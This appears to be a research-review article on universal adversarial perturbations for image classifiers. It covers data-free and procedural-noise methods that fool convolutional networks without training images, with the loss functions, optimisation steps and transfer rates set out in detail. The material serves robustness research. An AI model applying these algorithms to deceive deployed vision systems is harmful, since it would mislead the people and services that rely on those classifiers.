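# Universal adversarial perturbations made without training data, from untrained networks, or for another task

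## Universal perturbations, transfer and the two explanations

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and outputs a label, such as "Labrador" or "balloon". A change too small for a person to notice can make the network output the wrong label, and an image changed this way is called an adversarial example. In early work, researchers computed a new change for each image. A universal adversarial perturbation, or universal perturbation, is one pattern that an attacker computes once and can add to any image, and it changes the label of most images.

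Universal perturbations often work on networks the attacker never had access to, and researchers still disagree about why. Some of the evidence comes from perturbations made without images, with an untrained network, or with no network at all.

### Definitions

Write k(x) for the label that a classifier outputs on an image x, and v for the perturbation, a list of numbers with one entry for each colour value of each pixel. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, the paper that established the phenomenon and that appeared at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2017, looked for a v that meets two conditions:

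1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
2. k(x + v) ≠ k(x) for at least a share 1 − δ of images x

ξ is the perturbation budget, and the subscript p determines how size is measured. With p = ∞, size is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 means that no value can change by more than 10. (Papers that scale images from 0 to 1 write the same budget as 10/255.) With p = 2, size is Euclidean length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used budgets of 10 for p = ∞ and 2,000 for p = 2, each about 4% of the size of an average test image by the same measure.

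The second condition concerns the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added, regardless of the true label. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) note in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* that any cutoff for calling a perturbation universal depends on context.

The surrogate is the network on which an attacker computes the pattern, and the target is the network on which the attacker tests it. If they are the same network, the attack is white-box. Transfer is success on a target other than the surrogate.

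### The 2017 discovery

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built the pattern up image by image. Their algorithm starts from v = 0 and goes through a set X of training images, skipping any image whose label the current v already changes. For each other image, it computes the smallest further change that would take the perturbed image across the network's decision boundary (the surface in image space where the label switches) and adds this change to v. If the new v exceeds the budget, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest vector within the budget. It makes several passes over X and stops once the fooling rate on X is above the chosen threshold.

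Five runs on one network, with the images in a different order each time, gave five different universal perturbations that looked alike but were nearly orthogonal.

The team ran the algorithm on six convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image. X held 10,000 training images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. On 50,000 validation images that the algorithm had not used, patterns with a budget of 10 changed 93.7% of labels on VGG-F, 93.3% on CaffeNet, 84.0% on ResNet-152 and 78% to 79% on VGG-16, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. A pattern made from only 500 images, fewer than one per category, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new photographs.

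The patterns also transferred between networks. The one from VGG-19 changed 73.5% of labels on VGG-16, 64.0% on VGG-F and 53.6% on GoogLeNet. The weakest of the thirty pairings, from GoogLeNet to VGG-16, reached 39.2%. Rates were highest between closely related networks, at about 73% in both directions between VGG-16 and VGG-19 and 72% to 74% between CaffeNet and VGG-F. These higher rates look like an effect of architecture, but the experiment could not separate shared structure from shared data, because all six networks were convolutional and had trained on the same photographs.

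On CaffeNet, at a Euclidean norm of 2,000, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of images, while random vectors of the same norm fooled it on 10%. They estimated that a random vector would need a norm of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical image.

### Why the baseline matters

Random noise alone changed one label in ten, and other teams have found similar rates. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measured random noise at a budget of 10 on six ImageNet networks and got fooling rates from 8.4% to 12.9%. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, got 8.2% to 11.5% on four networks at the same budget, and 14.9% to 19.7% at a budget of 20. So if a pattern made without training data, from an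 untrained network or for another task changes 20% of labels, it beats noise by about ten percentage points at a budget of 10, but might beat it only slightly at a budget of 20.

Clean error, the share of images that a network gets wrong without any perturbation, matters for a similar reason. Suppose a classifier labels 700 of 1,000 images correctly, and a perturbation changes 450 labels. If 240 of those changes swap one wrong label for another and the other 210 make a correct label wrong, the fooling rate is 45% but accuracy drops by only 21 points, from 70% to 49%. This is a realistic worry, because the labels of images that a network already gets wrong may well be easy to change.

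Some researchers avoid the problem with a stricter count. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, which in the example gives 210 out of 700, or 30%. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) reports accuracy before and after the attack. A pattern computed on GoogLeNet alone lowered that network's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. It also lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 by 45.2 points and that of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, by 22.9 points.

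Mopuri and colleagues defend the looser definition, arguing that a fooling rate should measure how much the output changes, so that an inaccurate but stable network scores as stable. That is reasonable, provided that the noise baseline and the clean error are reported with it. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives a third definition, the share of adversarial examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. This definition cannot be applied to a pattern made without a surrogate, and it makes little sense for a surrogate with random weights, whose predictions are not meaningful to begin with. Rates computed under the three definitions are not comparable.

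### Two explanations of transfer

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explained universality geometrically. For many images, they computed the shortest direction across the decision boundary and found that these directions lie mostly in a low-dimensional subspace of image space. A random vector drawn from the 100 main dimensions of that subspace fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for ordinary random vectors. This explains how one pattern can work on many images, but not why a second network with different weights should be vulnerable in the same directions.

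One answer is that both networks learned the same things from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Networks trained on similar data use many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses one of these shared features for one network reverses it for the others. In one of the experiments they give as evidence, networks learned to classify ordinary images from non-robust features alone.

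The other answer is that the networks have a similar structure and so react alike to simple patterns, whatever they learned. Tsuzuku and Sato proved a version of this for a stack of convolutional layers without the non-linear steps. Whatever the weights, the input directions with the greatest effect on the output are single Fourier waves, meaning regular stripes of one frequency and orientation. If the network also shrinks the image along the way, the most sensitive directions are mixtures of a few such waves.

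Real networks are not linear, so the proof is only a guide to how they behave. In experiments, though, trained convolutional networks were highly sensitive to certain frequencies, while a multilayer perceptron (a network without convolution) trained on the same data mostly was not.

The two explanations are less separate than they look. Tsuzuku and Sato started from an older proposal by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. That proposal also assumed that different models learn similar functions. *Adversarial Example Decomposition* (2018) considers how much each factor contributes, and offers a method for splitting a perturbation into parts that depend on the architecture, on the data and on noise.

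Recent studies support both explanations. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a shared backbone (the main body of the network) mattered more for transfer under one attack method, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more under another. The study did not measure gradients or internal representations, so its account of the mechanism is an interpretation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found weak transfer between ordinary classifiers and stronger transfer between classifiers trained on adversarial examples, even when their architectures differed, so training aligned these networks without a shared architecture. Both studies concern perturbations computed for individual images, and universal ones may behave differently.

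*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves that if two networks compute the same function but represent images differently inside, every input perturbation that harms one harms the other equally, because their outputs are always the same. Transfer therefore doesn't establish that networks share features. It requires them to respond similarly to the input, which they can do with different internal features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared pairs of models that differed in their random seed and found 98% transfer when the data pushed both towards the same arrangement of features, and 5% when the features in the data were uncorrelated. Similar internal arrangements are thus one way to get a similar response.

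Other candidate explanations in *RobustBlack* (2024) are the surrogate's capacity, the alignment of perturbations with weight vectors, and the flatness of the loss around an adversarial example, though results on flatness conflict.

### What two networks can have in common

Much confusion comes from running together three different things that two networks might share.

The most basic is a bias present before training. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter everywhere, which limits what it can respond to even when its weights are random. Tsuzuku and Sato trained single layers with 3 by 3 pixel filters to respond as strongly as possible to one chosen wave. The layers also responded strongly to waves of neighbouring frequency, because filters that small cannot separate them. Researchers call a preference that comes from a network's structure alone an architectural inductive bias.

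Some learned filters are elementary, such as detectors for edges or stripes. They come from training rather than from the architecture, but they are useful for almost any task on photographs and carry little information about particular categories. If two networks both have stripe detectors, they share a learned feature, but we still know almost nothing about whether they recognise dogs in the same way.

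A learned class feature is a pattern that a network uses as evidence for a label. Some universal perturbations visibly contain such patterns. Park and colleagues saw shapes like dog heads and birds in perturbations they computed to push images towards a chosen class.

The claim that some perturbations can transfer between networks without shared learned features is better supported if "features" means class features than if it also includes edge and stripe detectors. Networks could be sensitive to simple textures because of their architecture or because of elementary filters they learned, and a high fooling rate for a stripe pattern does not show which.

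### Designs that handicap the source

Each kind of experiment takes away something different that an attacker would normally use to make the perturbation. In a data-free design, such as Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017), *Fast Feature Fool*, the attacker has a trained network but no images from its training distribution. In an untrained-surrogate design, the attacker's network still has its random initial weights. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) replaces the surrogate network with Perlin and Gabor noise, which are textures generated from a formula with a few settings. Cross-task designs keep a trained surrogate but test the perturbation on a network that does a different job, such as finding objects instead of naming them.

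| Design | What the source lacks | What the source still has |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary universal perturbation | Nothing | Training images, trained weights, architecture, the target's task |
| Data-free perturbation | Images from the training distribution | Trained weights, and with them whatever the network learned from its images; architecture; task |
| Untrained surrogate | Trained weights, and in the strictest versions images | Architecture, the scale and distribution of the random weights, the attacker's objective |
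| Pattern without a network | The surrogate | The designer's choice of pattern, often with settings tuned on trained networks |
| Cross-task transfer | The target's task | Trained weights, architecture, often similar photographs |

Methods that avoid training data or a surrogate network can still rely on other images or on trained networks. Mopuri and colleagues computed their data-free patterns for ImageNet networks without ImageNet images, but used 1,000 unrelated photographs to decide when to stop. Tsuzuku and Sato needed no surrogate to make their stripes. They chose the frequency by testing which one fooled trained networks most often.

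### The target is always trained

All these handicaps apply to the source. The target must be a trained network, because changing an untrained network's labels would only replace one meaningless output with another. This limits what any of the experiments can show.

Suppose a pattern computed on a network with random weights changes 40% of a trained target's predicted labels, far more than random noise does. The two networks cannot share a learned feature, because the first has learned nothing. But the target's vulnerability could still come from its training rather than its architecture. For example, convolution with random weights might favour striped patterns, and the target might react to stripes because training gave it stripe detectors.

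Tsuzuku and Sato's own results show how much training can matter. They attacked LeNet, a small convolutional network, with the wave that worked best for each dataset. The wave changed 0.4% of predicted labels when LeNet had trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 83.4% when it had trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs, even though the budget for CIFAR-100 was only a third as large. The architecture was the same, but the datasets differ in many ways, so this is not a controlled test of training. The difference is consistent with their proof. The structure of a linear convolutional network guarantees that its sensitive directions are waves, but its weights determine which waves have a large effect and how large that effect is.

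Similarly, the comparison with the perceptron suggests that convolution is needed for this weakness, but it cannot show that convolution alone is enough, because every network in the comparison had been trained.

Failures are also hard to interpret. If a pattern from an untrained surrogate is barely more effective than noise, transfer may require features that both networks have learned, or the attacker may have chosen a poor objective for a network with random weights.

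## Perturbations computed on a trained network without images

An attacker who has the trained network but no images cannot count how many predicted labels a perturbation changes, so data-free methods need a substitute goal. They usually look for a perturbation that by itself activates the network's internal units as strongly as possible, in the hope that these activations will overwhelm the network's response to any image the attacker later adds the perturbation to.

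### How the optimisation works

Mopuri, Garg and Babu introduced this approach in *Fast Feature Fool*. Each unit in a convolutional layer outputs a number, its activation, and in most classifiers a step known as ReLU then replaces negative activations with zero. Write aᵢ(v) for the mean activation of layer i after ReLU when the input is the pattern v, and K for the number of convolutional layers. The method looks for the v that minimises

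Loss = −log( a₁(v) × a₂(v) × … × a_K(v) ), subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ξ

The log of a product is a sum of logs, so doubling any layer's mean activation lowers the loss by the same amount, whatever its starting value. Minimising the loss therefore favours raising the activations of every layer. Mopuri, Garg and Babu also tried summing the activations without the log and got weaker patterns.

The procedure runs as follows:

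1. Fill v with random values between −10 and 10.
2. Feed v to the network as if it were an image, and record the mean activation after each convolutional layer.
3. Work out how the loss changes with each pixel of v, and adjust the pixels to lower it. The network's weights stay fixed.
4. Clip any pixel that has gone beyond −10 or 10.
5. Every 300 steps, shrink v to the range −5 to 5. Most pixels soon reach the limit, and after that clipping cancels further changes. Shrinking keeps the pattern but gives it room to develop.
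6. Stop when the loss levels off, and use the fooling rate on 1,000 held-out images to choose which version to keep.

Steps 1 to 5 use no images. The computation took one to two minutes on a single graphics card, while the original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took one to four hours with 10,000 images.

### What Fast Feature Fool achieved

In white-box tests on 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with a budget of 10, the patterns changed 81.6% of labels on VGG-F, 80.9% on CaffeNet, 56.4% on GoogLeNet, 47.1% on VGG-16 and 43.6% on VGG-19. Random noise of the same size changes 8% to 13% of labels.

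*Fast Feature Fool* also reports an average of 41.31% over the 20 transfer pairings, in which surrogate and target differ. The five white-box rates, which this average excludes, have a mean of 61.9%. The transfer rates range from 30.7% (VGG-19 to GoogLeNet) to 56.2% (CaffeNet to VGG-F), so even the worst pairing is about three times as effective as noise.

Perturbations computed with images still worked much better. The data-free perturbation from VGG-19 changed 38.2% of predicted labels on VGG-16, 39.9% on VGG-F and 30.7% on GoogLeNet, between half and two-thirds of the rates for the ordinary universal perturbation from the same network.

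The patterns from the deeper networks worked almost as well on other networks. VGG-16's pattern changed 47.1% of labels on VGG-16 itself and 46.5% on VGG-F, a much shallower network. Starting the optimisation for GoogLeNet, VGG-16 or VGG-19 from VGG-F's finished pattern instead of noise raised the fooling rate by 2.2 to 2.5 points.

Mopuri, Garg and Babu also tested transfer between networks trained on different photographs. They computed patterns on ImageNet networks and added them to the inputs of networks with the same architecture trained to sort scenes into the 205 categories of Places-205. The paper gives only the size of the change in fooling rate, not its direction. The change was 4.0 points for VGG-16, 6.1 for GoogLeNet and 18.6 for CaffeNet, though CaffeNet's pattern was tested on AlexNet, which differs slightly. For ordinary universal perturbations the changes were 18.9, 24.5 and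 30.1 points. Based on its white-box rate, VGG-16's data-free pattern must have changed either about 43% or about 51% of labels on the scene network.

So the effect hardly depends on which photographs the target was trained on, or on what its categories are. Mopuri, Garg and Babu attribute this to networks learning similar filters from different data. That is plausible, since both datasets consist of ordinary photographs, and networks learn about edges and textures from any such collection. But the surrogate and target also had the same architecture, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

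Computing a perturbation from photographs in a different dataset can work worse than using no photographs. On an ImageNet GoogLeNet, the original algorithm reached a fooling rate of 78.9% with ImageNet photographs but only 28.2% with photographs from Places-205. Fast Feature Fool reached 56.4% with no images. The original algorithm pushes particular images across decision boundaries, and those pushes seem to generalise poorly to images of another kind.

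### Supplying the mean and range of the data

Mopuri and colleagues followed this with a method they call GD-UAP. It replaces the mean activation of each layer with the Euclidean length of the layer's activations, written ‖lᵢ(v)‖₂:

Loss = −log( ‖l₁(v)‖₂ × ‖l₂(v)‖₂ × … × ‖l_K(v)‖₂ )

Length depends on squared activations, so the new loss gives more weight to units that already respond strongly. It did better than the old loss by an average of 3.2 points across three networks when both versions were given real photographs. GD-UAP also shrinks the pattern only once the share of pixels at the limit has stopped growing, instead of every 300 steps. Neither loss uses labels, so the team could also apply GD-UAP to networks for segmentation and depth estimation.

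A larger gain came from a small amount of information about the data. In the basic method the network sees only values between −10 and 10 during the optimisation, but in an attack the pattern sits on an image whose values run from 0 to 255. A pattern that excites units on its own may not excite them on top of so much stronger a signal. Mopuri and colleagues therefore drew random images d from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean as the training data, and a spread that puts 99.9% of values between 0 and 255. They then maximised the activations that d + v produces:

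Loss = −Σ_d log( ‖l₁(d+v)‖₂ × … × ‖l_K(d+v)‖₂ )

The random images contain no objects, edges or shapes, but the average white-box rate over six networks still rose from 57.6% to 69.2%, and the rate on VGG-19 rose from 40.7% to 64.7%. The mean rate over all 30 transfer pairings was 45.1%. With real training images instead of random ones, the white-box average reached 81.3%, and the rate on ResNet-152, the deepest network, went from 37.3% to 66.7%.

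When Mopuri and colleagues ran the original algorithm on the same random Gaussian images for GoogLeNet, the resulting perturbation changed 10.6% of labels, about as many as random noise does.

The method relies on the assumption that the more strongly a network responds to a pattern alone, the more the pattern will change its response to a real image. Mopuri and colleagues found this relationship in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. They also found that the layer's response to an image plus the pattern is not the sum of its responses to each, as it would be if the network were linear, but the method does not require linearity.

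They also measured the disturbance inside VGG-16 and found that it grew with every layer. At the input to the final classification layer, the change relative to the original signal was 0.0006 for random noise, 0.87 for the basic pattern, 1.14 for the pattern made with random images and 3.17 for the one made with photographs. The fooling rates rose in the same order, from 8.6% to 45.5%, 63.1% and 77.8%.

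### Textures and artificial images

Later methods looked for better starting points and better substitutes for photographs. *Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Prior Driven Uncertainty Approximation* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2019) presented PD-UA, which makes two main changes to the basic method.

One change is to switch off units at random, with probability 0.1, and average the loss over ten such passes. The stated reason is that maximising activations otherwise excites many units that respond to similar things, and that switching units off at random spreads the effect over more units. This is described as increasing the model's uncertainty, though the loss still measures the strength of activations.

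PD-UA's other change is to start from a texture of repeated circles instead of random noise. An extra term in the loss keeps the pattern's texture close to the original, and a filter on the updates favours broad patterns over fine detail. On ResNet-50, the texture accounted for most of the improvement. GD-UAP without random images reached 35.6%, and GD-UAP with the texture reached 63.7%. PD-UA reached 38.9% without the texture and 65.8% with it. The texture added only 6 points on VGG-16 and less than one on the shallow VGG-F.

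Liu and colleagues also tried eight textures made of circles, lines, squares, triangles or diamonds. The textures' final fooling rates on ResNet-50 ranged from 45.8% to 65.8%, with circles best. A filter that favoured fine detail cut the rate from 65.8% to 49.5%. Without any optimisation, the circle texture changed 43.7% of labels on VGG-16, compared with 45.5% for GD-UAP's optimised pattern.

These results fit the idea that networks are sensitive to simple repeated patterns, though training could be the cause. A texture was chosen because earlier research had found that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture to classify images.

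In 2021, Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, took a different route and returned to the network's final output. Write z(x) for the list of scores, one per category, that a network computes before it picks a label. Their loss is the cosine similarity of the scores with and without the pattern:

Loss = cos( z(x), z(x + v) )

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and falls as the directions diverge. Minimising it pushes the scores for x + v away from the scores for x, so the category that scored highest for x tends not to score highest for x + v. The attacker needs an input x but not its correct label.

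For x the team used "jigsaw images", artificial patchworks of smooth regions, coarse in some images and fine in others. The design copies two properties of photographs, which are mostly smooth locally and contain both broad and fine structure. The white-box rate averaged 84.1% over five networks. The same loss gave 61.4% with uniform noise as x, 67.9% with Gaussian noise, 62.1% with flat images and 79.4% with jigsaws of a single fineness.

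The jigsaws contain no objects, so their 16-point gain over Gaussian noise can't come from information about what photographs show. With ImageNet photographs the average was 94.2%. About half of the gap between jigsaws and photographs came from ResNet-152, where the rate was 65.4% with jigsaws and 90.2% with photographs. A small number of photographs worked nearly as well as the full set. With 64 photographs, plus cropped, rotated and flipped copies, the pattern for VGG-16 reached 96.0%.

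One of the team's measurements helps explain why the content of x matters so little. They compared VGG-16's response to an image plus a pattern with its responses to the image alone and the pattern alone. In most layers, especially the deep ones, the combined response was much more like the response to the pattern. The network reacts mainly to the pattern, even though the pattern is far smaller than the image in pixel values.

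Zhang and colleagues also improved transfer with a simple change, randomly resizing the pattern during the optimisation. The pattern computed on VGG-16 then lost three points on VGG-16 itself but gained eight on GoogLeNet and six on ResNet-152. A pattern that has to work at several sizes presumably depends less on the exact filters of one network.

### Attacking only the early layers

In 2023, Liu, Feng and colleagues, in *TRM-UAP*, went back to activations and changed which of them count. GD-UAP measures activations after ReLU. A unit whose value is negative outputs zero at that point, and a small change in its input still gives zero, so the optimiser gets no signal about how to switch it on. TRM-UAP looks at the values before ReLU and splits each layer's output Cᵢ into its positive part Cᵢ⁺ and its negative part Cᵢ⁻. It then maximises

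Σ_{i ≤ p} log ‖Cᵢ⁺(v)‖₂ − α × Σ_{i ≤ q} log ‖Cᵢ⁻(v)‖₂

The first sum makes active units more active. The second moves negative values towards zero, and some become positive, which activates those units. The constant α sets the balance between the two effects. If p covers every layer and the second sum is empty, the formula reduces to GD-UAP's.

The limits p and q can exclude the deepest layers from the sums. The argument is that early layers in different networks respond to similar general patterns, while deep layers respond to things specific to the network and its categories, so a pattern that excites the early layers should transfer better. The team also added noise and jigsaw images to the pattern and made them more complex during the optimisation.

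If this reasoning is right, data-free perturbations transfer between networks because the networks respond to simple features such as edges and stripes. But attacking the early layers doesn't show whether that response comes from training or from the architecture.

### Using the pattern as its own training data

Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, observed that an unfinished pattern already resembles particular objects to the network. DenseNet-121 labelled one of their patterns "safe" as a whole, but labelled crops of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Their method, PSP-UAP, therefore uses such crops in place of photographs.

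At each step, PSP-UAP adds random noise to the current pattern and treats the result as a picture. It cuts out ten random regions and enlarges each to full size. It then adds the current pattern to each region, rotates, rescales or shuffles the result, and adjusts the pattern to increase activations in the chosen layers. It gives the most weight to the regions for which the pattern has so far changed the network's output least.

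PSP-UAP's mean rate was 70.4%, compared with 60.0% for TRM-UAP, over the 20 transfer pairings among AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet. The paper's averages are higher because they include the white-box rates. The two methods had almost the same rates when GoogLeNet was the surrogate. Over the 12 pairings among four newer convolutional networks, PSP-UAP averaged 56.1% and TRM-UAP 45.0%.

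Lee and colleagues also searched for the share of convolutional layers that gave the best patterns, using the same procedure as TRM-UAP, and found that leaving out deep layers helped for some architectures but not others. The best share was 100% for AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, 90% for DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v3, 65% for ResNet-152, 55% for GoogLeNet and 20% for Inception-v3.

SGA-UAP, a 2023 method that computes its patterns from ImageNet photographs, did better than PSP-UAP on the surrogates themselves (95.9% on average against 90.0%) but worse in transfer (63.9% against 70.4%). Photographs seem to help a pattern fit its surrogate more than they help it transfer to other networks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the photographs, though, because PSP-UAP also rotates, rescales and shuffles its inputs, which improves transfer on its own.

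### Fooling rates compared

The table shows rates, in percent, for patterns computed on VGG-16 at a budget of 10. The equal budget matters because the rate depends on it. For PSP-UAP patterns computed on ResNet-50, raising the budget from 10 to 16 increased the average rate on four networks, including ResNet-50 itself, from 64.1% to 87.5%.

| Method | What the network sees besides the pattern | VGG-16 (white-box) | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | Figures from |
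|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | – | 8.6 | 8.4 | 10.3 | 9.0 | Mopuri and colleagues |
| Fast Feature Fool | Nothing | 47.1 | 42.0 | 34.3 | – | *Fast Feature Fool* |
| GD-UAP, mean and range supplied | Gaussian noise | 63.1 | 56.0 | 46.6 | 36.8 | Mopuri and colleagues |
| PD-UA | Nothing (starts from a texture) | 53.1 | 49.3 | 39.1 | 30.3 | Liu and colleagues |
| Cosine loss | Jigsaw images | 89.5 | 76.8 | 49.0 | 38.4 | Zhang and colleagues |
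| TRM-UAP | Noise and jigsaw images | 94.3 | 89.7 | 54.0 | 61.4 | Lee and colleagues |
| PSP-UAP | Crops of the pattern, with noise | 96.3 | 92.6 | 64.9 | 74.1 | Lee and colleagues |
| SGA-UAP | ImageNet photographs | 98.4 | 94.2 | 55.8 | 49.0 | Lee and colleagues |

Rows from different papers are only roughly comparable. Mopuri and colleagues reported white-box rates for GD-UAP of 63.1% on VGG-16 and 71.4% on GoogLeNet, while Lee and colleagues reported 90.0% and 45.9% for nominally the same method and budget. The difference must come from the implementation, the settings or the particular trained copies of the networks. A gap of ten points between two papers therefore means little. The last three rows are safer to compare because they come from one paper.

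### Where the learned features remain

The rise from 41% to 70% in average transfer is poor evidence that networks share weaknesses unrelated to what they learned from images. Each of these methods computes its pattern by following gradients through trained weights, which hold the features the network learned even when the method uses no photographs. A pattern that maximises activations is by construction one that the network's learned filters respond to strongly.

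The designers of these methods also supplied some information about images, including the mean and range of the data, textures and patchworks chosen to resemble photographs, and test images for deciding when to stop. Lee and colleagues computed their pattern without images, but they chose the settings for their transformations, and the number of crops, by testing on 1,000 images from ImageNet's training set.

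The PSP-UAP experiments test whether learned features contribute to transfer. If networks shared only a structural weakness for simple textures, giving a pattern object-like content should not help it transfer. On ResNet-152, Lee and colleagues found that crops of the pattern worked better than random noise, on both the surrogate and other networks. Rotating, rescaling and shuffling the crops improved the results, but doing the same to plain noise made them worse. They conclude that the meaningful content of the crops is responsible.

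The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Enlarging a crop also makes its texture coarser and adds variety, and the jigsaw results show that such variety helps a great deal even without objects. The labels "puck" and "slot" are weak evidence of meaning, because a classifier with 1,000 categories must choose one of them even for a picture of noise. A better control, which Lee and colleagues did not run, would use crops with the same mix of coarse and fine detail but with scrambled shapes. If those crops worked just as well, the gain would come from texture.

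The same paper also contains a result that points the other way. A pattern computed on DeiT3, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches instead of sliding filters over it, changed only 9.5% of DeiT3's labels but an average of 43.1% across the five older convolutional networks. TRM-UAP gave similar results, with 6.7% on DeiT3 and 36.0% on the convolutional networks. The more natural explanation is that convolutional networks react strongly to many kinds of structured pattern, because a pattern that hardly affects the network it came from is unlikely to work on another by disrupting features that both use to classify. However, DeiT3's weights had still been trained, and the loss, which was designed for convolutional layers, may suit a transformer badly.

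The target's training also matters. PSP-UAP's pattern from ResNet-152 changed 19.8% of labels on an Inception-v3 trained on adversarial examples, while its pattern from ResNet-50 changed 42.3% on an ordinary Inception-v3. The comparison is rough because the patterns came from different surrogates.

Mopuri and colleagues came closest to removing learned features from part of the target, by attacking a hybrid network whose first layers are a fixed mathematical transform and whose later layers are trained. Patterns computed on VGG-13 and ResNet-18, without random images or photographs, changed 28.9% and 25.3% of its labels. On fully trained networks, the VGG-13 pattern changed 35.1% of ResNet-18's labels and the ResNet-18 pattern changed 37.8% of VGG-13's. Much of the effect therefore does not require shared learned filters in the first layers. The drop might still overstate their role, because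 the fixed transform also keeps small changes in the input from growing, which would protect the network whatever the surrogate had learned.

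## Patterns made without any network

Unlike a data-free perturbation, a pattern drawn by formula is made without a trained network's weights. If such a pattern, like a computer-graphics texture or plain stripes, changes the labels that many networks assign, the effect cannot come from features that a surrogate network learned.

### Perlin and Gabor noise

Perlin and Gabor noise are types of procedural noise, textures that film and graphics studios use to add natural detail to images. Kenneth Co and colleagues at Imperial College London noticed that these textures look like universal perturbations computed on trained networks. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (first posted in 2018, published in 2019), they tested whether the textures also fool networks in the same way.

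Perlin noise starts from a square grid laid over the image, with a random direction attached to each grid point. Every pixel lies between four grid points. The program computes one number for each of the four, which depends on that point's direction and on where the pixel lies relative to it, and blends the four numbers smoothly into a value p(x, y). The result is a field of soft blobs. Co and colleagues add several copies of this field at finer and finer scales, called octaves, and pass the sum through a sine function:

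S(x, y) = p(x/λₓ, y/λ_y) + p(2x/λₓ, 2y/λ_y) + … (Ω terms)

G(x, y) = sin(2πφ · S(x, y))

The wavelengths λₓ and λ_y set the width and height of the blobs, and Ω is the number of octaves, between 1 and 4. The sine turns the blobs into curving bands, and a larger φ makes the bands thinner and more numerous.

Gabor noise consists of many copies of a small striped patch that fades out towards its edge:

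g(x, y) = exp(−πσ²(x² + y²)) × cos((2π/λ)(x cos ω + y sin ω))

λ is the spacing of the stripes, ω is their angle, and σ controls how quickly the patch fades. The program scatters copies of the patch at random points and adds them up. A fourth setting, ξ, is the number of stripe directions in the mixture, so ξ = 1 gives stripes that all run the same way. Either kind of noise has only four settings, whereas an ordinary universal perturbation has more than 150,000 values to choose.

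### Random settings and tuned settings

Co and colleagues attacked five convolutional ImageNet networks: VGG-19, ResNet-50, Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2, and a copy of Inception-ResNet v2 further trained on adversarial examples. They generated 1,000 Perlin and 1,000 Gabor patterns with random settings and added each to 5,000 validation images, changing each pixel value by at most 16. Their baseline was random noise that raised or lowered every pixel value by 16.

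They measured universal evasion, the share of images that the network labels wrongly once the pattern is added. This includes images it already got wrong, so it is not a fooling rate. Inception v3 mislabelled 22.3% of the images with no pattern at all, and its evasion rates, in percent, were:

| Pattern | Weakest | Median | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 26.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 |
| Gabor noise | 24.7 | 49.1 | 61.8 |
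| Perlin noise | 26.4 | 57.7 | 73.2 |

The medians are the most useful numbers because they describe patterns that nobody selected by testing them on the network. A typical Perlin pattern causes errors on 31 more images in every hundred than random noise does. The weakest patterns cause no more errors than noise, so structure alone is not enough to fool the network.

Patterns that worked on one network tended to work on the others, with a correlation of at least 0.80 between any two networks' evasion rates. The Perlin pattern that was strongest on Inception v3 had evasion rates of 86.7% on VGG-19, 77.4% on ResNet-50, 58.2% on Inception-ResNet v2 and 45.9% on the adversarially trained copy. These rates are 26 to 57 percentage points above the networks' error rates on clean images.

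An attacker who can query the target can search for better settings. Co and colleagues did this with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting. Testing on 50 images, the search found a Perlin pattern that reached 71.4% on the 5,000 separate images, and with 500 images it reached 72.9%. Only about one random setting in fifty does better than 70.2%. Tuning therefore gained about 14 or 15 points over the median, using fewer than 100 trial settings. That gain depends on information from the target, though four tuned numbers can't hold much of it.

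The highest figure in the study, 98.3% for Perlin noise on VGG-19, is the share of images fooled by at least one of 1,000 patterns, so it is not a universal rate. By the same measure, 10,000 samples of random noise reached 57.1%.

*Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* (2019) also found a large gap between Gabor patterns and random noise. On Inception v3, the median universal sensitivity, which measures how often a pattern changes a network's output, was 31.8% for Gabor noise and 11.8% for random noise. On ResNet-50, it was 37.7% for Gabor noise and 19.3% for random noise.

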